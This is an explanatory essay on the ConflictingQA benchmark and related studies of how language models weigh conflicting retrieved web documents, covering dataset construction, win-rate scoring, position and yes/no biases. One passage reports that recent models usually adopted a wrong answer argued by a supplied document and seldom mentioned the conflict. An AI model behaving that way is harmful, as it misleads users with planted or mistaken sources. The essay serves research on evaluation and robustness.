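# Yes/no questions with conflicting web documents as a test of what evidence sways language models

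## What the test asks, and the background it needs

ConflictingQA is a benchmark, a standard set of test items, for studying how language models answer questions to which web pages give conflicting answers. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) built it for *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, using contested yes/no questions and real web pages that support each answer. The experimenters give the model a question and two extracts that support opposite answers, then record which answer it gives. Other researchers have since built variants that use more documents, state each document's source, or use health questions that have an established answer.

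The paper's example question is "is aspartame linked to cancer". For Yes, Wan and colleagues show a Medical News Today article about a large observational study in which people who consumed a lot of artificial sweetener had a 13% higher risk of cancer. That figure covers all artificial sweeteners, though the association was clearest for aspartame and acesulfame-K. For No, they show a Reuters report that the International Agency for Research on Cancer planned to list aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". Most of the extract from that report presents criticism of the agency's review, and the named critics represent two industry bodies, the International Sweeteners Association and the International Council of Beverages Associations.

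The two pages disagree less than their labels suggest. Reuters also mentions a French study of 100,000 adults, very probably the one behind the 13%, and adds that the study could not prove that aspartame caused the extra cancers. Medical News Today notes that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved six such sweeteners as safe. The answer depends largely on whether "linked to" means a statistical association or a cause. The model cannot explain any of this because the prompt allows only Yes or No.

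### How a document reaches the model

Training on a very large body of text stores knowledge in a language model's numerical weights. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. Contextual knowledge is the text the model reads in its input when it answers a question. Answering does not change the weights, so a study published after training can affect the answer only through the input.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies that input. It means searching for documents that bear on a question and placing them in the model's input before it answers. The software first cuts each document into short extracts, here called paragraphs. A separate neural network then turns every paragraph into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that comes out similar for texts on similar matters. The question gets an embedding q of its own, and the software scores each paragraph p by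 the dot product of the two lists:

q · p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

The highest-scoring paragraphs go into the prompt. The score is one common measure of relevance, or how closely a paragraph matches the question. A cruder measure counts shared words. Neither has much to do with reliability. A paragraph that calls aspartame dangerous and one that calls it harmless can both match the question closely, and a trade association's press release can score as well as a journal article. The model has to weigh these paragraphs itself.

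The model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. For an answer of several tokens y₁ to yₙ, given an input x, these probabilities multiply:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A yes/no question reduces all of this to a single step. Wan and colleagues compared the probabilities of Yes and No when they had access to them, and asked commercial models for a one-word answer. That answer carries less information, since a model that gives Yes a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% both print Yes. Some later tests therefore compare the probability of Yes before the model sees any document (the prior) with the probability afterwards (the posterior).

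### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between two documents, or between a document and what the model learned in training. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) sorts earlier research by this distinction. New information is a frequent cause of the second kind of conflict, according to the survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), because the world has changed since the model was trained.

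Suppose a model answers Yes to the aspartame question when it has no documents. An experimenter can then add only the Reuters paragraph and see whether the answer changes to No. This tests whether the model follows a document that contradicts its prior.

Adding both paragraphs tests which of two opposing documents the model follows. The model's prior can distort the result here, because a model that already leans towards Yes will make the Yes paragraph look persuasive whatever its text. Wan and colleagues therefore instruct the model to use only the information in the text, though it may still draw on its memory. Their main measure is a paragraph's win rate, the share of its pairings with opposing paragraphs in which the model gives the answer that paragraph supports.

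Judging whether the model was right to follow a document requires a standard from outside the experiment, which ConflictingQA doesn't provide. Its questions are contested by design, so a high win rate shows that a paragraph was persuasive, but not whether it deserved to be.

Researchers have often built an answer to this last question into their scoring without much argument. Sun, Bai and Dredze, in *Task Matters*, object that earlier work mostly assumed a model should always rely on the passage it receives. The early experiments clearly rest on this assumption, and later ones clearly reverse it.

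### Memory against context: the earlier experiments

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took factual questions whose answer was a name, date, number or place and swapped that answer in the supporting paragraph for another. A paragraph on the First World War now had the United States declaring war on Taiwan. Asked whom the US fought, the model still answered Germany. To count such cases they kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly from the original paragraph, and computed a memorisation ratio

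M = o / (o + s)

where o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer and s the share on which it gives the substitute. In one of their tests o was 17% and s was 47%, so M was 17/64, or about 27%; the remaining answers matched neither. A model trained on news questions did far worse by this measure and returned the original answer up to 75% of the time. The ratio also rose with model size, from 60 million parameters to 11 billion.

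Longpre and colleagues treated the substitute answer as the right response and counted "Germany" as over-reliance on memory. That standard makes sense for a system that has to keep up with changing documents, but it is odd for this question, since the US did fight Germany.

These models had read one paragraph at a time. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, gave a model up to 100 and found that it hardly relied on memory. When they swapped the answer in every paragraph, the memorisation ratio was 3.6% on one set of questions and 8.5% on another. They trace the difference to training. On the first set, a single retrieved paragraph contained the correct answer about half the time, and 100 paragraphs contained it nearly 90% of the time, so a model that trains with 100 can nearly always copy the answer from them.

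The model relied more on memory when the paragraphs contradicted each other. Chen and colleagues swapped the answer in a random half of the paragraphs that contained it, and the model gave the original answer in 52% of cases and the substitute in 25%. On the second set, the figures were 59% and 15%. Swapping the answer in the top-ranked quarter of paragraphs changed about 30% of the model's answers, compared with 8% for a random quarter, which suggests that a few highly relevant paragraphs largely determined its answers. The model's confidence barely changed when the paragraphs conflicted. Most of this "memory" came from the final stage of training, which used questions of the same kind as the test, so it may be a poor guide to what a general-purpose chatbot has absorbed.

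Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected the edited text itself. If an experimenter makes London the capital of the USA and leaves the Washington Monument standing in it, the rest of the sentence still points to Washington, and a model may simply be reacting to a garbled paragraph. So they had ChatGPT write a coherent new one. Their procedure ran as follows:

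- Each of eight models answered a question without documents and wrote out the background to its answer.
- ChatGPT wrote a paragraph in support of a contrary answer.
- A separate model checked that each text really supported its answer, and the experimenters dropped the questions that failed.
- They also dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text.
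- The model then chose between its earlier answer, the contrary answer and "Uncertain".

Models tended to keep their earlier answers when given the edited paragraphs, as before, but not when given the coherent ones. The table gives memorisation ratios for questions about named people, places and works, grouped by the number of input paragraphs that supported the model's earlier answer.

| Model | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
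|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 91.0% |
| PaLM2 | 15.8% | 15.8% | 56.8% | 69.9% |
| Llama2-7B | 2.6% | 34.6% | 58.4% | 83.7% |

The rise from the first column to the third is weaker evidence than it looks for the strong confirmation bias that Xie and colleagues infer from it. A model with no memory, picking at random between two equally good paragraphs, would score 50% in the third column, and ChatGPT scored less than that. GPT-4 does favor the paragraph that agrees with its memory, and Llama2-7B favors it strongly on a set of true-or-false questions, where it scored 84.5%. But the model being tested wrote that paragraph, so familiar wording may explain part of the effect.

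Paragraph order influenced some models' answers more than paragraph content did. Llama2-7B kept its earlier answer 33.3% of the time when the paragraph supporting it came first, and 82.8% of the time when that paragraph came second. PaLM2 also favoured the second paragraph, ChatGPT slightly favoured the first, and order had little effect on GPT-4.

Wan and colleagues cite all three papers as showing that models are largely receptive to retrieved text. The results of Chen and colleagues fit that claim, as do Xie and colleagues' results with coherent paragraphs, but Longpre and colleagues found that their models were unlikely to trust the retrieved text over memory.

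Stronger models still have this problem. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions that all five could answer correctly unaided. Each question came with a document that argued for a wrong answer, so following the document, which the 2021 experiment rewarded, counted as a failure here. On every question set except one whose documents make openly absurd claims, the models gave the document's answer in most cases, and only about a third of responses mentioned any conflict.

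The datasets ConflictQA and ConflictingQA are easy to confuse. ConflictQA, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues distribute through their code repository, *LLM Knowledge Conflict*, contains factual questions with machine-written paragraphs tailored to what each model has memorized. ConflictingQA, by Wan, Wallace and Klein, contains contested questions with real web pages, so results on one dataset can't be assumed to hold for the other.

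### How people judge web pages

Wan and colleagues compare their models with human readers, drawing on earlier research on what makes a web page credible. For *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?* (2002), Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues had 2,684 people each judge two live sites, then sorted their comments by topic. The look of the site came up in 46.1% of comments, the accuracy of its information in 14.3% and its tone of writing in 9.0%. In a parallel study, fifteen health and finance experts paid less attention to looks and more to the depth and quality of the information. Metzger and Flanagin's review, *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online* (2015), reports that people commonly rely on quick rules of thumb, citing *Social and Heuristic Approaches to Credibility Evaluation Online* (Metzger, Flanagin and Medders, 2010) among other studies. The review's own list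 of cues includes scientific citations, lack of bias, the author's credentials and the relevance of the message. For *Understanding and predicting Web content credibility using the Content Credibility Corpus* (2017), Kakol, Nielek and Wierzbicki collected more than 15,000 evaluations of over 5,000 pages and used them to extend the list of factors that predict a credibility score.

Wan and colleagues infer from this literature that people care about references and a neutral tone, which had little effect on their models compared with relevance. But people also consider relevance, and their standards are less strict than this suggests. Participants in the study by Fogg and colleagues mentioned visual design most often, whereas the models in ConflictingQA receive only plain text, with no design or web address. The people in these studies were also rating how much they believed a site, while the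 model has to answer a question, so someone can find the Reuters report entirely credible and still answer Yes.

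## How the questions and web documents are collected

Wan and colleagues built their dataset by imitating a chatbot that searches the web before it answers, and they used language models for most of the work. GPT-4 first listed 191 categories, then wrote questions for each, which kept a few popular controversies from filling the dataset. The categories range from oncology and cryptocurrency to ufology. They include both "Volcanology" and "Vulcanology", two spellings of the same field, so nobody checked the list very carefully for duplicates.

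Wan and colleagues prompted GPT-4 for trivia-style questions with a yes/no answer and sources on both sides, and included eight examples in the prompt. Some of the examples are live disputes, such as whether red wine is good for the heart. Others have a settled answer, such as whether Coca-Cola once contained cocaine (it did). GPT-4's own questions are just as mixed. One of the ten they print is "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?", which nobody can answer with yes or no.

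Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MillStone*, object to the wording of ConflictingQA's questions. Language models tend to agree with whatever view a prompt implies, so a question like "Is Comic Sans a unprofessional font?" may itself push the model towards Yes. They list 18 such questions, though not all of them look loaded. "Has water been found on the Moon?" merely names one answer and not the other. Their own benchmark takes 107 issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, along with human-written arguments, and its prompts state both positions in varying order. These prompts are more neutral, but the benchmark covers only matters of opinion. Loaded wording also affects comparisons between paragraphs less than it affects the overall rate of Yes answers, because it favours every Yes paragraph collected for a question equally.

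### From one question to a set of paragraphs

In Wan and colleagues' example, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrites the question "is aspartame safe?" as an affirmative query, "Aspartame is safe. Aspartame isn't harmful.", and a negative one, "Aspartame is harmful. Aspartame isn't safe." Any word common to both queries, here "aspartame", goes in quotation marks so that Google matches it exactly. Wan and colleagues take the top 20 results for each query because they found that relevance dropped sharply after that.

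The two searches return up to 40 results in total, but fewer distinct pages, because many pages appear in both. Wan and colleagues found so much overlap that they suggested running only one of the searches in future. The overlap also means that the query can't be used to label which side a page takes. For example, a search for "aspartame is safe" returns many pages arguing the opposite.

Two models label each page's stance from its plain text. Claude Instant predicts how the page's author would answer the question. GPT-4 answers the question using only the text, after explaining its reasoning in two or three sentences. Wan and colleagues keep a page only if it is relevant and the two labels agree. The two tasks differ slightly, which probably makes the filter stricter. The reporter behind a balanced news article may have no view, even when most of the people quoted are on one side, so the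 filter is more likely to drop such articles than pages that argue a case.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, point out that the original paper gives no figure for agreement between human labellers. As a partial check on the labels, they reused 434 of the questions, 355 with pages on both sides and 79 without, and had three newer models judge every page again. The newer models found a conflict in 94% to 98% of the 355 and in 14% to 29% of the 79, though some of the conflicts in the 79 may come from a looser rule that counts partial support as support.

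This is more reassuring about whole questions than about single pages. If a question has four pages on one side and five on the other, one wrong label won't change the finding that they conflict. But some pages have no correct label. Liu and colleagues quote a page that reports research suggesting cats might understand human emotions, then concludes that no scientific evidence supports the idea. The dataset counts it as a Yes. Another page recommends "pleaded" to anyone who wants to be "unimpeachably correct" but allows "pled" as common usage, and the dataset counts it against "pled". Gemini 3.5 Flash disagreed with both labels.

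Later datasets include some human checking. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) used a similar pipeline to collect larger groups of documents, checked 100 stance labels by hand and confirmed 99. Some tests on health questions use documents labelled by experts.

The next step cuts each page down to one paragraph. TAS-B, a neural network trained for search, computes embeddings for overlapping windows of 512 tokens, each starting 256 tokens after the one before. A page of 1,280 tokens therefore yields four windows. Wan and colleagues keep the window whose embedding has the highest dot product with the question's, and they discard the page if even that score is below 95. (The number means something only for TAS-B, because the scale of the scores depends on the embedding model.)

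The window that best matches the question may not contain the page's best argument. A passage that keeps repeating "aspartame" and "safe" could score higher than the one that describes the trial. Because of the cut-off, every paragraph in the test is already fairly relevant. Wan and colleagues later use TAS-B again to measure relevance, so any effect they find comes from differences among paragraphs that all passed the cut-off.

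### The last filter, and what remains

The last filter uses the model under test. Wan and colleagues put each paragraph into the usual two-website prompt, with only the sentence "This website has no text" as the second website. If the model's answer differs from the paragraph's stance label, they remove the paragraph from that model's version of the dataset.

This separates misreading from persuasion. If a model mistakes a defence of aspartame for an attack on it, the paragraph's later losses to opposing paragraphs don't measure how convincing it is. But the filter can also remove paragraphs that the model read correctly and did not follow. Suppose a model already strongly favours No on whether aspartame is linked to cancer. A weak Yes paragraph may fail to change its answer even when shown alone, and the filter then removes the paragraph as if the model had misread it. The model has therefore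 given the answer supported by every remaining paragraph when shown that paragraph alone, and the least persuasive paragraphs may be missing.

The dataset for LLaMA-2 Chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has 238 questions from 144 categories. It contains 2,208 paragraphs, about nine per question, with an average length of 365 words. Wan and colleagues compute a win rate only for the 912 paragraphs they can compare with at least five others of the opposite stance.

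A side effect of this rule is that, on lopsided questions, the test scores only the side with fewer paragraphs. If a question has eight Yes paragraphs and three No paragraphs, each No paragraph has eight opponents and gets a win rate, while each Yes paragraph has only three opponents and gets none.

Because the last filter depends on the model, the test differs somewhat from model to model. To study which features go with a high win rate, Wan and colleagues draw a balanced sample for each model, with equal numbers of convincing and unconvincing paragraphs for each answer. The sample has 334 paragraphs for Vicuna, 318 for WizardLM, 304 for Claude Instant, 242 for LLaMA-2 Chat and only 38 for GPT-4. With 38 paragraphs, an ordinary correlation has to reach about 0.32 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with about 0.11 for 334. The lack of a significant correlation for GPT-4,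 the strongest model in the study, is therefore only weak evidence that a feature doesn't influence it.

### What the model does not see

Wan and colleagues leave out each page's web address, publication date, headings and visual design. Most leading models at the time did not take images as input anyway. For LLaMA-2 Chat, the dataset includes 527 addresses ending in .com, 175 in .org, 59 in .gov and 57 in .edu, but the model can't tell which kind of address a document came from unless the text reveals it.

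This prevents a well-known name from deciding the comparison by itself. But it also means the test can't show whether a model would favor a health agency over a company selling supplements, or a new page over the old one it corrects. Naphade's dataset has the same limitation. Later experiments put source labels back in, and one of them, *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), attaches them to invented facts so that the two sides are equally plausible.

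### Pages that only seem to disagree

Wan and colleagues wanted unambiguous questions on which sources really differ. Three of their own examples fall short of this.

The question "Are Coral snakes found in Africa?" is underspecified. The Yes page says that Old World coral snakes live in Africa, the Middle East and parts of Asia, and New World ones in the Americas. The No page describes the range of coral snakes in the southern United States, from North Carolina to Louisiana, and the extract from it doesn't mention Africa. Both pages can be correct, and a sensible assistant would ask which snakes the user means.

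The Yes and No pages for "Are Florida Panthers on the brink of extinction?" describe different periods. According to the Yes page, panther numbers plummeted while the state's human population nearly doubled over 30 years. According to the No page, the population is now "on the upswing" and its genetic diversity has improved. A reader would check the dates and probably go with the newer page, but the pipeline has removed them. The only remaining clue to which page is newer is the word "now" in the No paragraph, which an old page can also contain.

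The third question is whether artificial sweeteners are safe for diabetics. One page reports a study that linked large amounts of erythritol to heart attacks and strokes. The other explains that the body needs no insulin to process xylitol, so diabetics can eat it safely. These are different substances and different risks. (The paper's table prints the erythritol warning as the affirmative answer and the xylitol passage as the negative one, which looks like a mix-up.)

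In all three cases, the model's choice shows how it interpreted the question or which paragraph stayed closer to the question's wording, not which evidence it treats as stronger. The coral snake example is especially hard to interpret because the paragraph that names Africa both answers the question better and matches its wording more closely. Wan and colleagues present the three cases as illustrations and don't estimate how common such pairs are, so it is hard to say how much these pairs affect the averages.

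Newer datasets try to distinguish these cases. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) has a separate label for two diagnoses that are both correct but differ in detail, such as a broad syndrome and the specific germ that causes it. ConflictingQA would count such a pair as a Yes and a No.

### Real pages or machine-written ones

Machine-written documents would avoid much of this trouble, because an experimenter can make two of them contradict each other exactly and keep everything else the same. Real pages also differ in length, tone, topic and quality, so it is harder to tell why a model favored one of them. *MAGIC* (2025) describes a trade-off between realistic conflicts that cover few cases and synthetic ones that are easy to produce in bulk but less natural. Wan and colleagues chose real pages because earlier work had mostly used uncontroversial factual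 questions, and they wanted the variety of arguments that people put online. Conflicting pages aren't hard to find, since *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* reports that Google Search returned them for as many as 25% of unambiguous questions.

*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (December 2024) makes the most direct comparison of real and synthetic evidence. For this paper, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues built DRUID, a dataset of 1,329 claims, most of them from fact-checking websites. They searched for each claim on Google and Bing, cut the pages into chunks of up to 200 words and used a commercial ranking model to choose the best chunks. Each claim has up to five pieces of evidence, including the fact-checker's own summary. Two people labelled the stance of each of the 5,490 pieces. The stance was evidently not always obvious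 to them, since their agreement was 0.71 overall (on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and ranged from 0.50 to 0.80 between websites.

Half of the evidence retrieved for DRUID either took no clear side or was insufficient to judge the claim. ConflictingQA discards such pages, though a chatbot would often have to work with them. For 451 of the claims, about a third, DRUID contains at least one piece of evidence for the claim and one against it.

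Hagström and colleagues compared DRUID with two synthetic datasets, ConflictQA and CounterFact. ConflictQA is Xie and colleagues' collection of machine-written paragraphs, and CounterFact consists of single sentences with a fact swapped, such as "Geoffrey Hinton is employed by BBC". They counted how often the evidence contradicted what Llama 3.1 8B answered from memory. This happened for 97% of supporting evidence in CounterFact, 71% of refuting evidence in ConflictQA and 58% of supporting evidence in DRUID. They conclude that such conflicts are rare in real data, but the 58% figure for DRUID makes that an overstatement. The comparison with ConflictQA is also weak, because it sets refuting evidence against supporting evidence.

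Their main measure is how far evidence moves the model. The model judges a claim as True, False or None, and for each of these answers they compare the probability before and after it sees the evidence, scaled by how far it could have moved:

- If the probability rises: change = (after − before) / (1 − before)
- If it falls: change = (after − before) / before

A rise from 60% to 80% scores 0.5, and a fall from 60% to 30% scores −0.5. They average the three changes, reversing the sign for the two answers that the evidence does not support. The result runs from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the model moved away from the evidence.

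On both synthetic datasets, supporting evidence had much more influence than refuting evidence, which often produced negative scores. On DRUID, negative scores were rare and supporting evidence had less effect. Hagström and colleagues suspect that the synthetic text caused the difference. Language models wrote ConflictQA's claims and some of its supporting paragraphs, so other models may be easily swayed by them, while CounterFact's sentences are strange enough to confuse a model. Hagström and colleagues tested only two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, but their result is a good reason to distrust claims that models are "stubborn" when those claims are based only on synthetic text.

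Results on DRUID also complicate Wan and colleagues' central finding that relevance matters most. The similarity between a claim and its evidence barely predicted whether the model followed the evidence, although word overlap was the best predictor for supporting paragraphs in ConflictQA. The model in the DRUID experiment sees one piece of evidence and no opposing evidence, so the two results don't directly conflict. Hagström and colleagues also describe ConflictingQA as synthetic, which is true of the edited paragraphs that Wan and colleagues use in some experiments but not of the original pages.

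Later work by an overlapping team supports the same conclusion. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven methods for improving how models use documents, on 11 models including GPT-4.1. Three of the methods brought models to almost perfect scores on CounterFact's contradictory sentences but produced no comparable gains on DRUID or on paragraphs from Wikipedia. Without any of these methods, larger models generally did worse on CounterFact and better on the other two datasets, so synthetic sentences can give the wrong impression of which models use documents well. The contradictory Wikipedia paragraphs were also partly artificial, with one answer swapped for another, so DRUID was the only one of the three datasets with unedited text.

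Some newer datasets combine original and generated text. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* keeps the original text for 70% of its 5,781 items and uses GPT-5 to supply conflicting evidence or dates for the rest. The correct answers still come from the source datasets or from people.

Real and machine-written text were never as separate as these comparisons assume. One ConflictingQA page about praying mantises refers to "the six sections of a mannitol", which is a sweetener. The author, or more likely a program for rewording articles, must have meant a mantid. Machine-written text may also have an advantage in the search. According to *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), neural search models can rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with a similar meaning because of patterns in their training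 data. If TAS-B has this bias, repeating the collection on today's web would favour machine-written paragraphs when selecting what the tested model reads.

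## The choice between two documents and the win rate

After filtering, Wan and colleagues pair every Yes paragraph for a question with every No paragraph. They show the model the two texts as Website 1 and Website 2, without the sites' names or addresses. They instruct it to "Use only the information in the above text to answer the question" and to answer only Yes or No.

For GPT-4 and Claude Instant, the answer is the word that the model writes. For the open models (LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna and WizardLM), Wan and colleagues compare the probabilities of "The answer is yes" and "The answer is no", because these models often start a response with some other word. The two sentences differ only at the end, so the probabilities of the shared words cancel out. With x for the prompt:

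P("The answer is yes" | x) / P("The answer is no" | x) = P(yes | x, "The answer is") / P(no | x, "The answer is")

The shared opening matters because a chat model's first-token probabilities can favor a different answer from the one it goes on to write. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave chat models multiple-choice questions and compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability against the written answer. On general knowledge questions, the two differed 51.4% of the time for LLaMA-2 Chat with 7 billion parameters, 35.3% with 13 billion and 13.2% with 70 billion. On survey questions about public issues, the smallest model reached 66.2%, partly because it often refused to answer. Supplying "The answer is" helps with a model that would have begun with "Sure", but one that would have refused or hedged is still recorded as taking a side, because one of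 the two answers always has the higher probability.

Written answers can be unreliable too. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024), most models did no better than chance on most prompts about the plausibility of events, although the probabilities they gave to sentences showed that they knew a good deal about the subject. I would not call either method the correct one, but the scores for LLaMA-2 Chat and GPT-4 come from somewhat different measurements.

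### Counting the wins

Take a Yes paragraph p and the No paragraphs n₁ to nₖ for the same question. Let w(a, b) be 1 if the model answers Yes when a is Website 1 and b is Website 2, and 0 if it answers No. With both orders included, the win rate of p is

WR(p) = (w(p, n₁) + w(n₁, p) + … + w(p, nₖ) + w(nₖ, p)) / 2k

For a No paragraph, the same sum counts No answers. Suppose p meets five No paragraphs, the minimum that Wan and colleagues accept. That makes ten trials, which might turn out like this:

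| Opponent | Answer with p first | Answer with p second |
|---|---|---|
| n₁ | Yes | Yes |
| n₂ | Yes | Yes |
| n₃ | Yes | No |
| n₄ | Yes | No |
| n₅ | Yes | No |

Seven of the ten answers are Yes, so the win rate is 0.7. But p would also get 0.7 if it beat three opponents in both orders, split the trials with a fourth and lost both to the fifth. In that case, the answer would depend on the text in four of the five pairings. In the table, it depends on the text in two, and in the other three the model follows whichever paragraph comes first. Distinguishing these patterns requires looking at the answers for each order.

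Ten trials is also a small sample. Wan and colleagues report an average of 6.54 comparisons per paragraph, or about 13 trials when each pair is shown in both orders, so one changed answer moves the score by nearly 0.08. The trials also aren't independent, since each pair of texts is used twice and all the Yes paragraphs for a question are compared with the same No paragraphs.

### Two models that ignore the text

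A model might always give the answer supported by Website 1. If the experimenters always put the Yes paragraph first, every Yes paragraph would then get a win rate of 1 and every No paragraph 0, which would look like a strong preference for the Yes evidence. If they showed each pair in both orders, each paragraph would win exactly half of its trials, and the win rates of 0.5 would correctly indicate no difference between the texts.

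Some current models come close to this. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that judge which of two chatbot responses is better. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, picked the first response in over 99% of judgments on pairs shown in both orders. Other models prefer the second. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts in 908 cases when the two texts were swapped. It picked the second text both times in 794 of those cases and the first text both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 inconsistent cases in the same test, with no strong lean either way. Judging responses differs from answering a question with two web pages, but the prompt has the same form.

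Running both orders removes the advantage of a position, but it doesn't bring back the preferences that the position overrode. Liu, Liu and colleagues work out how much is lost. In their model, a judge picks the first text with probability

σ(γx + β), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is how much better the first text is, γ is the judge's sensitivity to that difference, and β is the pull of the first position. The average over both orders, from the point of view of one text, is

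m(x) = ½ (σ(γx + β) + σ(γx − β))

When two texts are equally good, x is 0 and m is exactly ½, as it should be. When they differ slightly, the averaged choices respond as if the judge's sensitivity were about γ(1 − D²) instead of γ, where D is the share of first-position choices minus the share of second-position choices when the texts are equally good. A judge that picks the first of two equal texts 90% of the time has a D of 0.8 and keeps only 36% of its sensitivity. For example, if an unbiased judge would choose a text 73% of the time, this judge chooses it only about 60% of the time, even after averaging over both orders. The model that always follows Website 1 has a D of 1 and therefore no sensitivity left.

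Liu, Liu and colleagues tested this prediction on 15 real judges. They estimated position effects on one set of prompts and measured the loss of sensitivity on another, and the predicted and observed losses correlated at 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. They recommend recording which text came first and estimating the position effect along with the other quantities, instead of averaging it out.

In ConflictingQA, a weak link between a feature and the win rate may mean that the feature doesn't affect the model's choice, or that it does but the model often chooses by document order instead. This is most a problem when comparing models, because a model strongly affected by order will seem insensitive to every feature. Comparing features within one model is safer. The order effect weakens the apparent effects of relevance and style in roughly the same proportion, so it can't easily explain why one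 matters more than the other.

Now imagine a model that always answers Yes. Every Yes paragraph gets a win rate of 1 and every No paragraph gets 0, whichever comes first, so running both orders does nothing. (In practice the last filter would catch this model. It would answer Yes to each No paragraph shown alone, and the filter would remove them all. A model that merely leans towards Yes can pass.)

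A model's lean towards Yes could create false findings about which features of a paragraph sway it. A page that links aspartame to cancer will probably use the words "linked to cancer", while a page on the other side may talk about safety. If Yes paragraphs tend to share more words with the question, a model that leans towards Yes will give higher win rates to paragraphs with more shared words, even if the wording has no effect on it. Wan and colleagues therefore look for relationships between features and win rates in balanced samples, where knowing that a paragraph supports Yes doesn't help predict whether it is convincing.

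Balancing only removes paragraphs, so it can't recover information hidden by a model's lean toward one answer. If a model answers Yes in every trial on a question, all the Yes paragraphs for that question have a win rate of 1, whether they are strong or weak. The question then drops out because it has no unconvincing Yes paragraphs to balance the convincing ones. This may be one reason GPT-4's balanced sample is so small, though Wan and colleagues don't explain its size.

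An experimenter also cannot assume that models lean toward "yes" or "no" by a standard amount and subtract it. Triedman and Shmatikov asked five models about all 107 of their issues without supplying any arguments. Each model favoured the "pro" position on most issues, from 57.7% of them for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 78.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) found a lean toward "no" on tasks with legal texts. Braun asked each question once with two named options, such as "Valid" or "Void", and once as a yes/no question. On the English tasks, GPT-4o gave the negative verdict 1,265 times out of 3,394 with named options and 2,145 times when that verdict was "No". The other four models also gave the negative verdict more often when it was "No".

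Braun concludes that the models favour the word "No" whatever it means, since "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" also seemed to produce extra No answers from four of the five. I think this misreads the numbers. In that wording, "No" means that the clause is valid. GPT-4o had answered "valid" 2,129 times with named options, so a consistent GPT-4o would have said "No" 2,129 times, but it did so only 1,476 times. All five models said "No" less often than their earlier answers implied. That looks more like a bias towards calling clauses invalid than a bias towards the word "No". Either way, a model's bias evidently depends on the material and the wording, and it may differ from one ConflictingQA question to the next.

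### What a win rate measures

If a model answers Yes in 80% of all the trials on a question, the Yes paragraphs for that question have an average win rate of exactly 0.8 and the No paragraphs 0.2. These averages would be the same whether the Yes paragraphs were better or the model leaned towards Yes before reading them. Comparing a paragraph with others that support the same answer to the same question is therefore more informative than looking at a win rate of 0.8 by itself.

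A paragraph's win rate depends on its opponents. Suppose Yes paragraph A beats the first of two No pages and loses to the second, while Yes paragraph B loses to the first and beats the second. Each has a win rate of 0.5. If three near-copies of the first No page are added, A's win rate rises to 0.8 and B's falls to 0.2, although neither paragraph has changed. Nothing in the scoring prevents this, and web articles do get copied.

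Such reversals are plausible. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that models comparing chatbot responses can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Rankings then depend on which chatbot is used as the standard opponent, so the paper recommends comparing every chatbot with every other. ConflictingQA already compares each paragraph on one side of a question with every paragraph on the other, so no single opponent determines a score. But the set of opponents still depends on Google's results and the filters, and a win rate of 0.7 against weak paragraphs isn't equivalent to 0.7 against strong ones. As Naphade points out, real searches also seldom return one page for each side, so a paragraph that does well in paired comparisons may not do well when the model sees many pages at once.

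A high win rate doesn't show that the answer is true. It also doesn't show that the documents changed the model's answer, because the test has no trial without documents to compare with. Two models could both give a Yes paragraph a win rate of 0.7 even if, without documents, one would always answer Yes and the other always No. The No pages would then have changed the first model's usual answer in three trials out of ten, while something in the documents would have changed the second model's in seven. Strong leanings like these are common. Triedman and Shmatikov found that in 222 of 575 combinations of a model and an issue, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time before it read any arguments.

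Insofar as a model follows the instruction to use only the text, its answer is a judgment about which answer the two texts support. A model could consistently answer Yes in this test and still answer No without the texts. But models are unlikely to follow the instruction fully. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that models had trouble taking an answer from their input when it contradicted what they had learned in training, and relied more on training as the input grew longer. ConflictingQA's prompts are short by comparison, which should reduce this reliance. The win rate therefore reflects both how the model reads the texts and what it learned in training, in proportions that the test can't determine.

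### Asking the model directly

It would be much cheaper to ask the model how convincing it finds each paragraph. Wan and colleagues tried this. They showed the model one page at a time, asked how credible the source was on a scale from one to five, and allowed no other answer. The rating is an average of the five options, weighted by the probability the model gives to each:

rating = 1 × P(one) + 2 × P(two) + 3 × P(three) + 4 × P(four) + 5 × P(five)

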